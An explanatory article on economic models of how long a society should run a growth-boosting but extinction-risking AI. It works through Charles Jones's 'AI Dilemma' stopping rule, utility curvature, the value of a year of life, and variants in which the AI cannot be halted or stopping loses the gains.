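# How long to run a risky AI: economic models of growth, extinction risk and when to stop

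## The choice and the quantities behind it

Some economists model advanced artificial intelligence as a technology that makes living standards rise much faster than usual while it runs, but also brings some chance of human extinction each year. A society with such a technology has to decide whether to use it and, if so, how long to run it before stopping for good. The central model of this decision comes from Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University. He set it out in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), and the journal version is *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

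In the standard example, the AI raises the growth of consumption per person (the goods and services an average person uses in a year) to 10% a year. It also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can switch it off, which ends the danger but also stops growth, so consumption stays at the level it has reached.

Ten per cent annual growth is a generous assumption. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, points out that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electricity, semiconductors and the internet did not change the pace. Perhaps each of those inventions only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same. In the kind of growth model Jones works with, reaching 10% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. He assumes 10% anyway, to give AI the benefit of the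 doubt. He also thinks the AI most likely to transform living standards is the one most likely to threaten human survival.

### Hazard, survival and growth

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per year that extinction happens, given that it has not happened yet. To get from a yearly chance to the chance of surviving a whole run, let S(t) be the probability that humanity is still alive after t years. Over a short stretch of time dt, the chance of extinction is δ·dt, but only a surviving world can be lost, so S falls by δ·S·dt. That gives dS/dt = −δS. The function that starts at 1 and shrinks in proportion to its own size is the exponential, so after a run of T years

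S(T) = exp(−δT), and total risk = 1 − exp(−δT).

If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the total risk is about 9.5% after ten years, 33% after forty and 63% after a hundred. Adding up the yearly risks would give 10%, 40% and 100%, which is too high because the risk in year forty matters only if the world has survived the first thirty-nine.

Consumption compounds in the other direction. If it starts at c₀ and grows at rate g, it stands at c₀·exp(gT) when the run ends.

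| Run time | Total risk, δ = 1% | Total risk, δ = 2% | Consumption multiple, 10% growth | Consumption multiple, 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 18% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 40 years | 33% | 55% | 55 | 2.2 |
| 100 years | 63% | 86% | about 22,000 | 7.4 |

Jones describes the table's two hazards, 1% and 2%, as "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off behaves. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), he cautions that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. He was still uncertain in January 2026, when he told Gilson (2026), "We don't quite know what the risk is".

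Surveys of experts do not provide a value for δ, the annual hazard, partly because they usually ask about total risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. A hazard of 1% a year produces a total risk of 10% in ten and a half years, but a hazard of 0.26% a year produces the same total in forty, so converting the survey answer into a δ requires assuming a run time.

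A constant hazard is a simplification. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), study cases in which the hazard rises with consumption, on the view that a richer AI-run economy is more dangerous. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Steady growth at rate g then makes the hazard rise linearly, as εgt, where ε measures how strongly the hazard responds to consumption. The probability of surviving to time t is exp(−εgt²/2), which falls slowly at first and then steeply, and the expected time to extinction is √(π/(2εg)). Faster growth therefore brings extinction sooner on average, whereas in Jones's base model g and the hazard δ are independent.

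### The planner and the future

Someone has to weigh the two columns of the table against each other. Economists give the job to a planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone so as to maximise expected total welfare, where "expected" means weighted by probability. When Jones presented the model at Markus’ Academy, a Princeton lecture series, in May 2023, the planner's aim was the probability of survival times the utility from consumption. In full, for a population of N people,

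expected welfare = exp(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀·exp(gT)).

Here u(c) is the utility, or welfare, one person gets from a year of life at consumption c. Extinction adds nothing to the sum because Jones sets the utility of death to zero.

The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less than present welfare. Welfare t years from now gets a weight of exp(−ρt), and adding up those weights over an endless future gives 1/ρ. At a discount rate of 5%, the whole future is worth 20 times this year's welfare, and at 1%, 100 times. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, puts official American and British rates at roughly 2% to 4%, and notes that people who give great weight to future generations usually choose less than 1%. He adds that one can also read ρ as the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI.

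The factor N/ρ doesn't affect how long the planner runs the AI, because it multiplies the value of every option equally. This follows from a drastic simplification in Jones's base model, where all the risk and all the growth arrive at once, at the start. The planner picks T, and if humanity survives, everyone consumes c₀·exp(gT) forever. When growth and risk arrive year by year instead, patience does affect the choice of T.

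The planner also gives extinction no extra weight. A certainty that 10% of people die is as bad as a 10% chance that everybody dies, because each person faces a 10% chance of death either way. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that taking their view would mean more caution than his numbers imply.

### Utility and its ceiling

For u(c), Jones uses a form common in macroeconomics with a constant added:

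u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The curvature γ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. The benefit of one more unit of consumption, u′(c), is c^(−γ). When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) takes 2 as a reasonable value, based on research on saving, asset prices and labour supply. This use of γ is key to the paper's explanation of why richer countries spend more on health.

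In most economic problems, the constant ū doesn't affect the choice. Someone choosing between two jobs will choose the same one if we add five units of utility to both. But ū matters a great deal when one of the options is death, because only the living receive it, a point Hall and Jones credit to the economist Sherwin Rosen. Setting the utility of death to zero is only a convention, since the choice depends on the gap between living and dying. With death at zero, though, life must have positive utility to rank above it. For γ above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative at every level of consumption (with γ = 2 and c = 1 it equals −1), so a planner who used that term alone would rank extinction above ordinary life. Adding a large enough ū makes the utility of ordinary life positive.

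The ceiling comes from the same negative term, which shrinks towards zero as consumption rises but never turns positive. Utility therefore approaches ū but never reaches it. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, but it rises slowly, since each further unit of utility requires multiplying consumption by about 2.7. In Hall and Jones's everyday version of the argument, a third car or another television adds little to a year's utility, while an extra year of life adds a whole year's worth.

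### What a year of life is worth

To set ū, one needs to know how much people value being alive compared with being richer. The measure is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the utility of a year of life into an amount of consumption, and dividing that by c gives v, the same amount measured in years of consumption. If utility rose in a straight line from zero, v would be 1, and a year of life would be worth what a person consumed in it. Curvature makes v larger, because the first dollars of the year, which buy food and shelter, do far more good than the last.

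Jones gets his figure from the value of a statistical life, which regulators use to decide how much to spend on safety. It puts a price on small risks of death. According to Gilson, Jones explains that valuing a life at $10 million means being willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of one death. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. That is 6.25 times consumption per person, which is about $40,000 a year. Jones rounds the ratio to 6.

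The inputs are less certain than the single digit makes them look. *Personal consumption expenditures per capita* (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis 2026) puts consumption at $40,662 in 2017 and $55,870 in 2023, the year of Jones's paper. Using the newer figure and the same $10 million, Jones in 2025 valued a remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, which over 40 years makes each year of life worth 4.5 times annual consumption. The official value of a life has also risen. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the American health department's central estimate as $14.1 million, with 40.7 years remaining at age 40. Spread evenly, that is about $346,000 a year, or 5.7 times consumption in 2025. But the department discounts future years before dividing, which at a 3% rate gives $611,000 per year of life and raises the ratio to 10. Jones's planner also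 discounts the future, so the higher figure is arguably the consistent one.

If we measure consumption so that today's American level is 1, then u′ equals 1 today and utility starts at 6 whatever γ is. This makes ū equal to 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise the utility of a year of life only from 6 to 7, so in the base model no amount of consumption could justify a total risk above one in seven. With γ = 3, the limit is one in thirteen.

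The value of a year of life also rises as people get richer, and γ determines how fast. With γ = 2, v is 2.5 for someone on half the American average and 13 for someone on twice the average. With logarithmic utility, the figures are 5.3 and 6.7. Jones infers that poor people and poor countries would accept gambles that rich ones would refuse. A planner who considers only one average person leaves out this disagreement.

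Whether a ten-year run is worthwhile depends heavily on these numbers. The chance of surviving it is 90.5%, and consumption grows to 2.7 times its starting level. With logarithmic utility and a starting value of 6, utility rises to 7 and expected welfare is 0.905 × 7 = 6.33, which is better than the 6 from never switching the AI on. With γ = 2, utility rises only to 6.63 and expected welfare is 6.00, so the run gains nothing. The table repeats the calculation for the other starting values and gives the change in expected welfare compared with never running the AI.

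| Curvature | v today = 4.5 | v today = 6 | v today = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | +10.6% | +5.6% | −0.5% |
| γ = 2 | +3.2% | 0.0% | −3.8% |
| γ = 3 | −0.8% | −3.0% | −5.6% |

The growth rate and the hazard are the same in every cell. Switching from Jones's 2025 inputs to the health department's discounted figure turns the run from a gain into a loss for γ = 1 and γ = 2. The ten-year length is arbitrary, and the planner can choose a better one. With γ = 2 and a starting value of 6, a shorter run is better than leaving the AI off.

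## Jones's rule for how long to run the AI

The planner can find the best length of time to run the AI by checking whether one more year would raise expected welfare. In Jones's simple model, where all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, the planner can work this out exactly.

### The stopping rule

Expected welfare from a run of T years is

W(T) = exp(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c), where c = c₀·exp(gT).

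As T increases, the chance of survival shrinks at rate δ. Consumption grows by g·c per year, and each extra unit adds u′(c) to utility. Differentiating W with respect to T puts the two effects side by side:

dW/dT = exp(−δT) × (N/ρ) × [g·c·u′(c) − δ·u(c)].

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so running for longer raises welfare whenever g·c·u′(c) is larger than δ·u(c). Dividing both sides by δ·c·u′(c) leaves u(c)/(u′(c)·c) on one side, which is v(c), the value of a year of life. The planner therefore keeps going while v(c) is below g/δ, and halts at the consumption level c* where

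v(c*) = g/δ.

Jones calls g/δ the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the ratio is 10. When the AI run starts, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, and the run ends when it is worth 10 years.

In percentage terms, one more year of running the AI raises the utility of survivors by g/v(c) and lowers the chance of surviving by δ. In the first year, the gain is 10%/6, or about 1.67%, against a loss of 1%. As people get richer, v rises and the gain shrinks, until at v = 10 it equals the 1% loss. If γ is 1 or more, v always rises with consumption, so the gain can equal the loss only once, and that is the best time to stop.

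The rule doesn't depend on population or the discount rate. A larger population means more lives to lose but also more people to enrich. A more patient planner puts more weight on the future that extinction would destroy, and equally more on the higher consumption that survivors would enjoy. Steady population growth doesn't change the rule either, because it only replaces ρ with ρ minus the growth rate.

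Population growth caused by the AI changes the rule. Houlden considers an AI that adds people while it runs, perhaps through better medicine or by letting humanity settle other planets. If the population grows at rate n as a result, the rule becomes v(c*) = g/(δ − n), so each percentage point of population growth offsets a percentage point of hazard. Once n is as large as δ, the planner never has a reason to stop the AI. This result assumes that the planner adds up welfare across everyone who exists, so that new people can make up for the risk to those already alive.

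The rule sets a target level of consumption, and the planner runs the AI until consumption reaches it. With γ = 2 and the standard numbers, the target is 57% above today's American level, whatever the starting point. A society at half the American level would run the AI for about eleven and a half years, while one already at the target would never switch it on. Because the target is fixed, the planner has no reason to revise the plan along the way. Twenty years into a forty-year run, the survivors are twenty years from the same target, and the risk they have already survived doesn't affect whether they should continue.

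### Forty years or four and a half

To get numbers, we need v(c) for Jones's utility function. Dividing u(c) by u′(c)·c gives

v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1, and v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) when γ is above 1.

Setting each expression equal to g/δ and solving for consumption gives

c* = exp(g/δ − ū) when γ = 1,

c* = [(g/δ + 1/(γ−1)) / ū]^(1/(γ−1)) when γ is above 1,

and in both cases T* = (1/g) × log(c*/c₀). If the formula gives a c* below c₀, the best run is zero, because the AI can only be run forwards.

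For example, if γ = 2, then ū is 7, so c* = (10 + 1)/7 = 1.57. Consumption reaches that level after 4.5 years of 10% annual growth. The table shows Jones's results for a hazard of 1%, with today's consumption set to 1 and v starting at 6. The last column, calculated from his formulas, compares expected welfare with never running the AI.

| Curvature | Best run, T* | Consumption multiple, c* | Total risk | Gain in expected welfare |
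|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 years | 54.6 | 33% | 11.7% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% | 1.4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% | 0.7% |

All three planners stop when v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches 10, but they differ in how much richer people must become before that happens. With logarithmic utility, v rises by one each time consumption is multiplied by 2.7, so going from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 after a 57% increase. With γ = 3, v rises with the square of consumption, so a 27% increase is enough.

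Jones compares the 55-fold increase with the growth in American GDP per person since 1870, which is about 18-fold, and with the gap between the United States and the least developed countries, which is around 50-fold. For that gain, a planner with logarithmic utility accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Jones told SIEPR that he found this surprising.

Expected welfare is nearly flat around its peak at forty years. For a planner with logarithmic utility, it is 6 without the AI (leaving out the constant N/ρ). Calculations from the model give 6.55 for a run of 20 years, 6.67 for 30 years and 6.70 for 40 years. The last ten years raise expected welfare by about half a per cent and total extinction risk from 26% to 33%. A 20-year run brings more than three-quarters of the gain of a 40-year run, at a total risk of 18%. Someone who accepts logarithmic utility and a 1% hazard therefore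 has only a weak reason to prefer forty years to thirty, and a small extra dislike of extinction would reverse that preference.

Jones already had these results when he lectured in May 2023. The summary by Markus' Academy (2023) reports the same 40 years, 55-fold growth and one-in-three risk, and it describes T as the intensity of use, to be thought of as "years of use". A draft from September 2023 has the same formulas and table as the November working paper. In November, Jones wrote of running the AI for "the equivalent of" 40 years, which is more careful because nothing in the model takes time.

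The abstract of the journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, contains the same question in almost the same words. But in slides from October 2025 that draw on the published paper, Jones gives the acceptable risk as 33% for logarithmic utility and "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. The working paper's formula gives 4.4% for γ = 2, so the slides' figure fits γ = 3 better. The slides also treat the danger as a one-time chance of extinction, with no option to stop the AI early, and don't show how Jones got the 2%.

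### The highest hazard worth starting at

When Jones doubles the hazard to 2%, it is best not to run the AI at all, for every value of γ in his table. The benefit-cost ratio falls to 5, which is below the value of a year of life, 6 at the start. The first year of running the AI would raise utility by 1.67% but carry a 2% chance of extinction, and later years would be worse.

The hazard at which the planner is just willing to begin follows from putting today's consumption into the rule:

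δ = g/v(c₀) = 10%/6 ≈ 1.67%.

The AI stays off above this starting threshold. Curvature, γ, does not appear in the formula because v is 6 today for any γ. Planners with γ of 1, 2 and 3 therefore agree on whether to switch the AI on, and disagree only about when to switch it off.

Under logarithmic utility, there is a shortcut that shows how quickly the run shrinks as the hazard approaches the threshold. Over T years log c rises by gT, so v rises by gT as well. The planner stops when v(c₀) + gT = g/δ, and dividing by g gives

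T* = 1/δ − v(c₀)/g.

The first term, 1/δ, is the average time until extinction if nobody ever halted the AI. The second is 6/0.1 = 60 years. At a hazard of 1%, the planner therefore runs the AI for 100 − 60 = 40 years. The run falls to 23 years at 1.2%, 11 at 1.4%, two and a half at 1.6%, and zero at 1.67%. Near 1%, each additional hundredth of a percentage point of hazard shortens the run by about a year. To choose between running the AI for 40 years and for 11, the planner would have to tell a hazard of 1% from one of 1.4%, and nobody can estimate the danger of a future AI that precisely.

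The threshold also depends on the value of a year of life, and Jones's 6 is one of several defensible figures. His 2025 inputs imply about 4.5, and the American health department's discounted figure implies about 10. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a paper on whether society should pause scientific research, uses a much lower value. Following assumptions used by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, its baseline model uses logarithmic utility and sets the utility of a year of life today at 2 for everyone, which is a v of 2 in Jones's notation. The baseline model leaves out extinction, so this value was not chosen for a gamble like Jones's, but it shows how widely reasonable-looking inputs can differ. The next table applies Jones's formulas to all four values, with 10% growth. The run lengths assume a hazard of 1%, and total risk is in brackets.

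| v today | Starting threshold | Best run, γ = 1 | Best run, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 80 years (55%) | 13 years (12%) |
| 4.5 | 2.2% | 55 years (42%) | 6.9 years (7%) |
| 6 | 1.67% | 40 years (33%) | 4.5 years (4%) |
| 10 | 1.0% | none | none |

If a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the standard example is exactly at the threshold and the AI stays off, even under logarithmic utility. If it is worth only two, a planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 30 years at the 2% hazard that Jones's planner refuses, and accept a total risk of 45%. Both the "one-in-three" result and the "never start" result therefore depend on v.

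### Why a safer AI can lead to more total risk

In this model, a planner with a safer AI often takes more risk overall, because they respond to the lower hazard by running the AI for longer.

Under logarithmic utility this is easy to see from the shortcut. Multiplying T* by δ gives

δT* = 1 − δ·v(c₀)/g,

and total risk is 1 − exp(−δT*). At the starting threshold of 1.67%, δT* is zero and the planner takes no risk. As δ falls, δT* climbs towards 1, and total risk climbs towards 1 − exp(−1), which is about 63%. The table shows calculations from the model for a range of hazards, again with 10% growth and v starting at 6.

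| Hazard per year | γ = 1: run | γ = 1: total risk | γ = 2: run | γ = 2: total risk | γ = 3: run | γ = 3: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years | 9.5% | 0.9 years | 1.4% | 0.5 years | 0.7% |
| 1.25% | 20 years | 22% | 2.5 years | 3.1% | 1.3 years | 1.7% |
| 1% | 40 years | 33% | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 2.4 years | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 years | 50% | 11 years | 5.3% | 5.7 years | 2.8% |
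| 0.1% | 940 years | 61% | 27 years | 2.6% | 14 years | 1.4% |

With logarithmic utility, total risk keeps rising as the hazard falls from row to row of the table. With γ = 2, it rises at first, peaks at about 5.4% when the hazard is roughly 0.6% a year, and then falls. It rises at first because the run is so short just below the threshold that a small drop in the hazard lengthens it many times over. It falls later because utility has a ceiling, and people eventually become so rich that more growth adds almost nothing. When the hazard drops from 0.5% to 0.1%, a fifth of its earlier level, the run only lengthens from 11 years to 27. The pattern is the same with γ = 3, with a peak of about 2.9%.

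The planner is still better off with a safer AI. Suppose utility is logarithmic and safety research halves the hazard from 1% to 0.5%. If the run stayed at 40 years, total risk would fall from 33% to 18%, and expected welfare would rise from 6.70 to 8.19. Extending the run to 140 years raises expected welfare to 9.93, but it also raises total risk to 50%. With γ = 2, keeping the original 4.5-year run would cut total risk to about 2.2%, but the planner prefers an 11-year run, which raises it to 5.3%.

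Jones told SIEPR that investments in reducing the risk are "really valuable", and in the model a lower hazard always raises expected welfare if the AI is worth running at all. But it doesn't always make survival more likely, because people may respond by running the AI for longer. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would therefore want a limit on how long the AI runs as well as a lower hazard.

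The bottom row is also a reason to doubt logarithmic utility over such long runs. After 940 years of 10% growth, consumption per person would be today's level times a 41-digit number. No physical economy could supply that, and the result depends on people still gaining a full unit of utility each time their consumption grows another 2.7-fold.

### When curvature is below 1

Jones concentrates on γ of 1 and above, which he considers the relevant cases, and remarks that the other case is easy to work out. When γ is below 1,

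v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ).

Consumption now enters with a negative power, so the first term shrinks towards zero as people get richer, and v approaches 1/(1−γ). If γ = 0.7, matching today's v of 6 requires ū to be about 2.67, and v then falls from 6 towards 3.33. The percentage gain from running the AI for another year, g/v, therefore rises from 1.67% towards 3% as people get richer.

At a hazard of 1%, the gain exceeds the loss in the first year and by a wider margin every year after, so the planner never stops the AI. The chance of survival falls toward zero (it is below 1% after 500 years), but expected welfare keeps rising because utility if people survive grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks.

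At a hazard of 2%, running the AI for the first year lowers expected welfare, as it does for Jones's planner. Expected welfare keeps falling until about year 16, when v has dropped to 5. This equals g/δ, so the stopping rule is satisfied, but stopping then gives the lowest expected welfare of any run length. Expected welfare then rises without limit, passing its starting level at about year 32. A planner who looked only one year ahead would therefore leave the AI off, while one who considered every possible run length would run it forever. Both would leave it off only if the hazard were at least 3%, which is (1−γ)·g.

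When γ is just below 1, utility behaves more like logarithmic utility. If γ is between 5/6 and 1, matching a v of 6 today makes ū negative, so v still rises with consumption, but never above 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the planner halts after about 88 years if the hazard is 1.2%, compared with 23 years under logarithmic utility, and never halts if the hazard is 1% or less.

In the extreme case where AI brings infinite consumption, a planner with a γ of 1 or below would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise treats utility without a ceiling as a counterfactual case, and finds that the gains from AI can outweigh the loss of the future only in that case.

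## How choosing a duration differs from all-or-nothing adoption

Jones's working paper also contains a second model, in which the planner can't choose how long to run the AI. The planner either adopts it permanently or never uses it. All the danger comes at the moment of adoption, when there is a single chance, p, that everyone dies. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year forever with no further danger. (Jones writes δ for this chance too, but it is a one-off probability and not a yearly hazard.)

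### The highest one-off risk worth taking

In this model welfare builds up year by year, and the economy keeps growing without the AI, at an outside growth rate of 2%. Let U(g) be total discounted welfare when consumption grows at rate g. The planner adopts the AI if (1 − p) × U(10%) is greater than U(2%), so the highest acceptable risk, or cutoff, is

p* = 1 − U(2%)/U(10%).

Jones's effective discount rate is 2%, which combines impatience, births and a 1% yearly death rate. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, then

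U(g) = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g).

The first term is the welfare from living at the utility ceiling forever. The second is the welfare lost while people are still below that ceiling, which is smaller when growth is faster. U is 325 without the AI and 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The table compares Jones's cutoffs with the total risks from his duration model. In the first row, γ is 1.01 in his second model and exactly 1 in his first.

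| Curvature | Cutoff for a one-off risk | Total risk of the best run, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| γ near 1 | 35% | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.4% |

These cutoffs assume that the AI brings no health gains, which would raise them a great deal.

In both models curvature matters, because a utility ceiling limits what growth can be worth. Jones writes that the second model "basically confirms" the first, but the close match between their numbers is a coincidence. The cutoff formula has no yearly hazard, so the first cutoff is 35% whatever the hazard in the duration model. In the duration model, the total risk of the best run under logarithmic utility rises from 33% to 50% if the hazard is 0.5% a year, and falls to zero if it is 2%. The cutoffs also depend on outside growth, which the duration model leaves out. If outside growth is zero, they become about 44%, 12% and 7%.

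The two sets of numbers are easy to confuse. Jones's 2025 slides give 33% as the acceptable one-off risk under logarithmic utility, but in the working paper 33% is the total risk over a forty-year run that people can end at any time.

### Forty years or nothing

We can compare the two choices within the duration model. Take γ = 2, 10% growth and a 1% hazard. Expected utility is 6.00 with no AI and peaks at 6.08 with a run of 4.5 years, so a planner who can choose the duration runs the AI for that long. If the only options are a forty-year run and no run, the planner refuses, because the forty-year run gives an expected utility of 4.68.

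The table gives details for several fixed runs. The "most risk worth taking" is each run's cutoff, 1 − 6/u(c), where u(c) is utility if humanity survives.

| Curvature | Fixed run | Utility if humanity survives | Total risk | Most risk worth taking | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years | 6.36 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 6.08 |
| γ = 2 | 10 years | 6.63 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.00 |
| γ = 2 | 40 years | 6.98 | 33% | 14% | 4.68 |
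| γ = 1 | 10 years | 7.00 | 9.5% | 14% | 6.33 |
| γ = 1 | 40 years | 10.0 | 33% | 40% | 6.70 |
| γ = 1 | about 95 years | 15.5 | 61% | 61% | 6.00 |

With γ = 2, people would accept at most a 14% risk in exchange for forty years of AI use, but the actual risk is 33%. The same AI is still worth using for a few years, because most of the benefit comes early while the risk each year stays the same. A planner who considers only the forty-year option would conclude that the AI is too dangerous to use at all.

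With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts the forty-year package, which happens to be the best run, but would also accept much longer ones. A ninety-year package has a total risk of 59%, and its last fifty years reduce expected utility from 6.70 to 6.10, but that is still better than never using the AI. All-or-nothing choices can therefore lead to too much use of an AI as well as too little.

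An all-or-nothing cutoff depends on the total gain and total risk of a run, while the best run time depends on what the next year adds to each. With γ = 2, the marginal gain and loss are equal at 4.5 years, where the net gain is largest. The net gain falls to zero at about ten years. This break-even point is about 95 years with γ = 1 and about 5.3 years with γ = 3.

### Deciding one year at a time

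The planner can decide one year at a time instead of committing to 4.5 years at the start. Suppose the planner reviews the AI once a year and considers only whether one more year is worthwhile. With γ = 2, the first year raises survivors' utility by 1.6%, for a 1% risk. The gain shrinks each year. It is just enough to justify the fifth year, but the sixth would add only 0.9%, so the planner stops after five years. This is the best duration if the planner can stop only at the end of a year. With logarithmic utility, a planner who decides the same way stops after forty years.

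This works because the hazard is constant while the gain from another year keeps falling. Once a year isn't worth its risk, no later year will be either, which makes this what mathematicians call a monotone stopping problem. In any monotone problem, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best stopping time. Ano (2026) sets out this result, which goes back to Chow and Robbins, in *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems*.

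Looking only one step ahead isn't always the best strategy. *Learning While Searching in the Continuous-Time Parking Problem* (2026) shows this numerically for a driver who compares each free parking space only with the next one. The strategy also fails in the earlier case of γ = 0.7 and a 2% hazard, where only the later years of running the AI bring a net benefit.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use a similar yearly comparison for firms developing a dangerous technology. A firm whose rival has stopped should continue as long as the percentage growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard (g/v > δ in Jones's notation). Firms in the model discount future profits, but the discount rate doesn't affect when to stop. Profits stay at the same level forever after a halt, so discounting reduces the gain from continuing and the possible loss in the same proportion. Spreading growth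 and risk over the years is therefore not enough to make patience affect the run time. Patience matters once something else changes over time, such as consumption growing without the AI.

### If people cannot halt the AI

Choosing a duration makes sense only if people can halt the AI, keep what they have gained, and avoid most of the danger by stopping early. The first condition may not hold. SIEPR's article on Jones's work refers to "a future where AI can't be turned off". According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to slow AI development. If those methods still have to be developed, people can't yet count on being able to stop AI.

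We can calculate how much this matters by letting growth and risk arrive year by year, with a 2% discount rate and no outside growth. If nobody can ever halt the AI, the hazard δ acts like extra discounting, because people are less likely to survive to each future year. With γ = 2, running the AI forever is worth 7/(0.02 + δ) − 1/(0.12 + δ), compared with 6/0.02 = 300 for never starting. The table shows the highest hazard at which starting is worthwhile.

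| Curvature | If people can halt the AI | If they can never halt it |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 1.67% | 1.08% |
| γ = 2 | 1.67% | 0.27% |
| γ = 3 | 1.67% | 0.15% |

With γ = 2, losing the ability to stop reduces the acceptable hazard to about a sixth of its former level. Planners who can stop at any time agree on whether to start, whatever their γ. Without that option they disagree, because they also have to value a distant future of very high consumption, and they value it differently depending on γ.

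A temporary lock-in is less serious. If people can't halt the AI for some years after starting it, a planner in Jones's duration model would still start it as long as the lock-in is shorter than the break-even run, which is about ten years with γ = 2 and 95 years with logarithmic utility.

*The Economics of p(doom)* uses all-or-nothing comparisons because Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible. They argue that competition would push people to hand decisions over to AI, and that AI's abilities would keep growing faster than human abilities. With 30% growth under AI, a 3% discount rate and a γ of 1.5, their planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (The text gives this as 0.0028%, but the table lists a probability of 0.0028.) The limit rises to 45% with logarithmic utility.

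The planner in this model faces a yes-or-no choice because the takeover is irreversible, but the planner's extreme caution comes mostly from the high value the model places on life. Utility is zero when consumption is 1, and the published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. Using Jones's value and keeping the other assumptions raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

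### If stopping means losing the gains

A halt might also destroy some of the wealth the AI has created. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a fully automated economy in which people no longer understand the technology and can't run the factories themselves. If the AI stops working, they have to rebuild with their own labour and might fall back to primitive technology.

Even a short run may not be worthwhile if stopping the AI undoes part of the growth. Suppose a halt undoes two-fifths of it, leaving the equivalent of 6% a year instead of 10%. In Jones's duration model, the benefit-cost ratio then falls from 10 to 6. A ratio of 6 equals the value of a year of life at the start, so the planner never switches the AI on.

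If growth and risk again arrive year by year, but a halt takes away everything people have gained, the best choice is either to run the AI forever or never to start it. The benefit of another year is now only the extra consumption during that year. That benefit grows as the AI makes people richer, so if one year is worth its risk, every later year is too. With a 1% hazard and a 2% discount rate, another year is worthwhile only once utility has risen from 6 to 9. With γ = 2, utility never exceeds 7, so the planner leaves the AI off. With logarithmic utility, it reaches 9 after thirty years. Running the AI forever is worth 311 in this case, compared with 300 for never starting, so the planner starts it and never halts it.

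Whether people can keep the gains depends partly on where the danger comes from. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes state hazard, which builds up the longer AI stays at a given level of capability, from step hazard, which comes with each advance to a higher level. If the danger is all step hazard, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, people can stop developing stronger AI and keep using what they have without further risk. If there is also state hazard, people may have to switch off the existing AI to be safe, and could lose much of its output.

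### If most of the risk comes at the start

Two AIs can carry the same total risk over forty years but call for different choices. If the risk builds up evenly, people can avoid most of it by stopping early. If it all comes when they switch the AI on, stopping early avoids none of it, so the only decision is whether to start.

Some cases fall between choosing a duration and all-or-nothing adoption. Suppose switching on the AI carries a one-off 1% chance of extinction, followed by the usual hazard of 1% a year. With γ = 2, the best run is still 4.5 years, because survivors of the first risk face the same choice as before. Expected utility is 0.99 × 6.08 = 6.02, slightly better than never starting. But a planner who looks only one year ahead would refuse, because a one-year run has an expected utility of 5.97. The planner therefore has to compare the whole run with never starting, but can decide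 year by year once the AI is on.

The highest starting risk worth taking is 1.35% with γ = 2 and 10.5% with logarithmic utility. These cutoffs are much lower than Jones's 4.9% and 35%, partly because survivors in his second model face no further danger and can enjoy fast growth forever.

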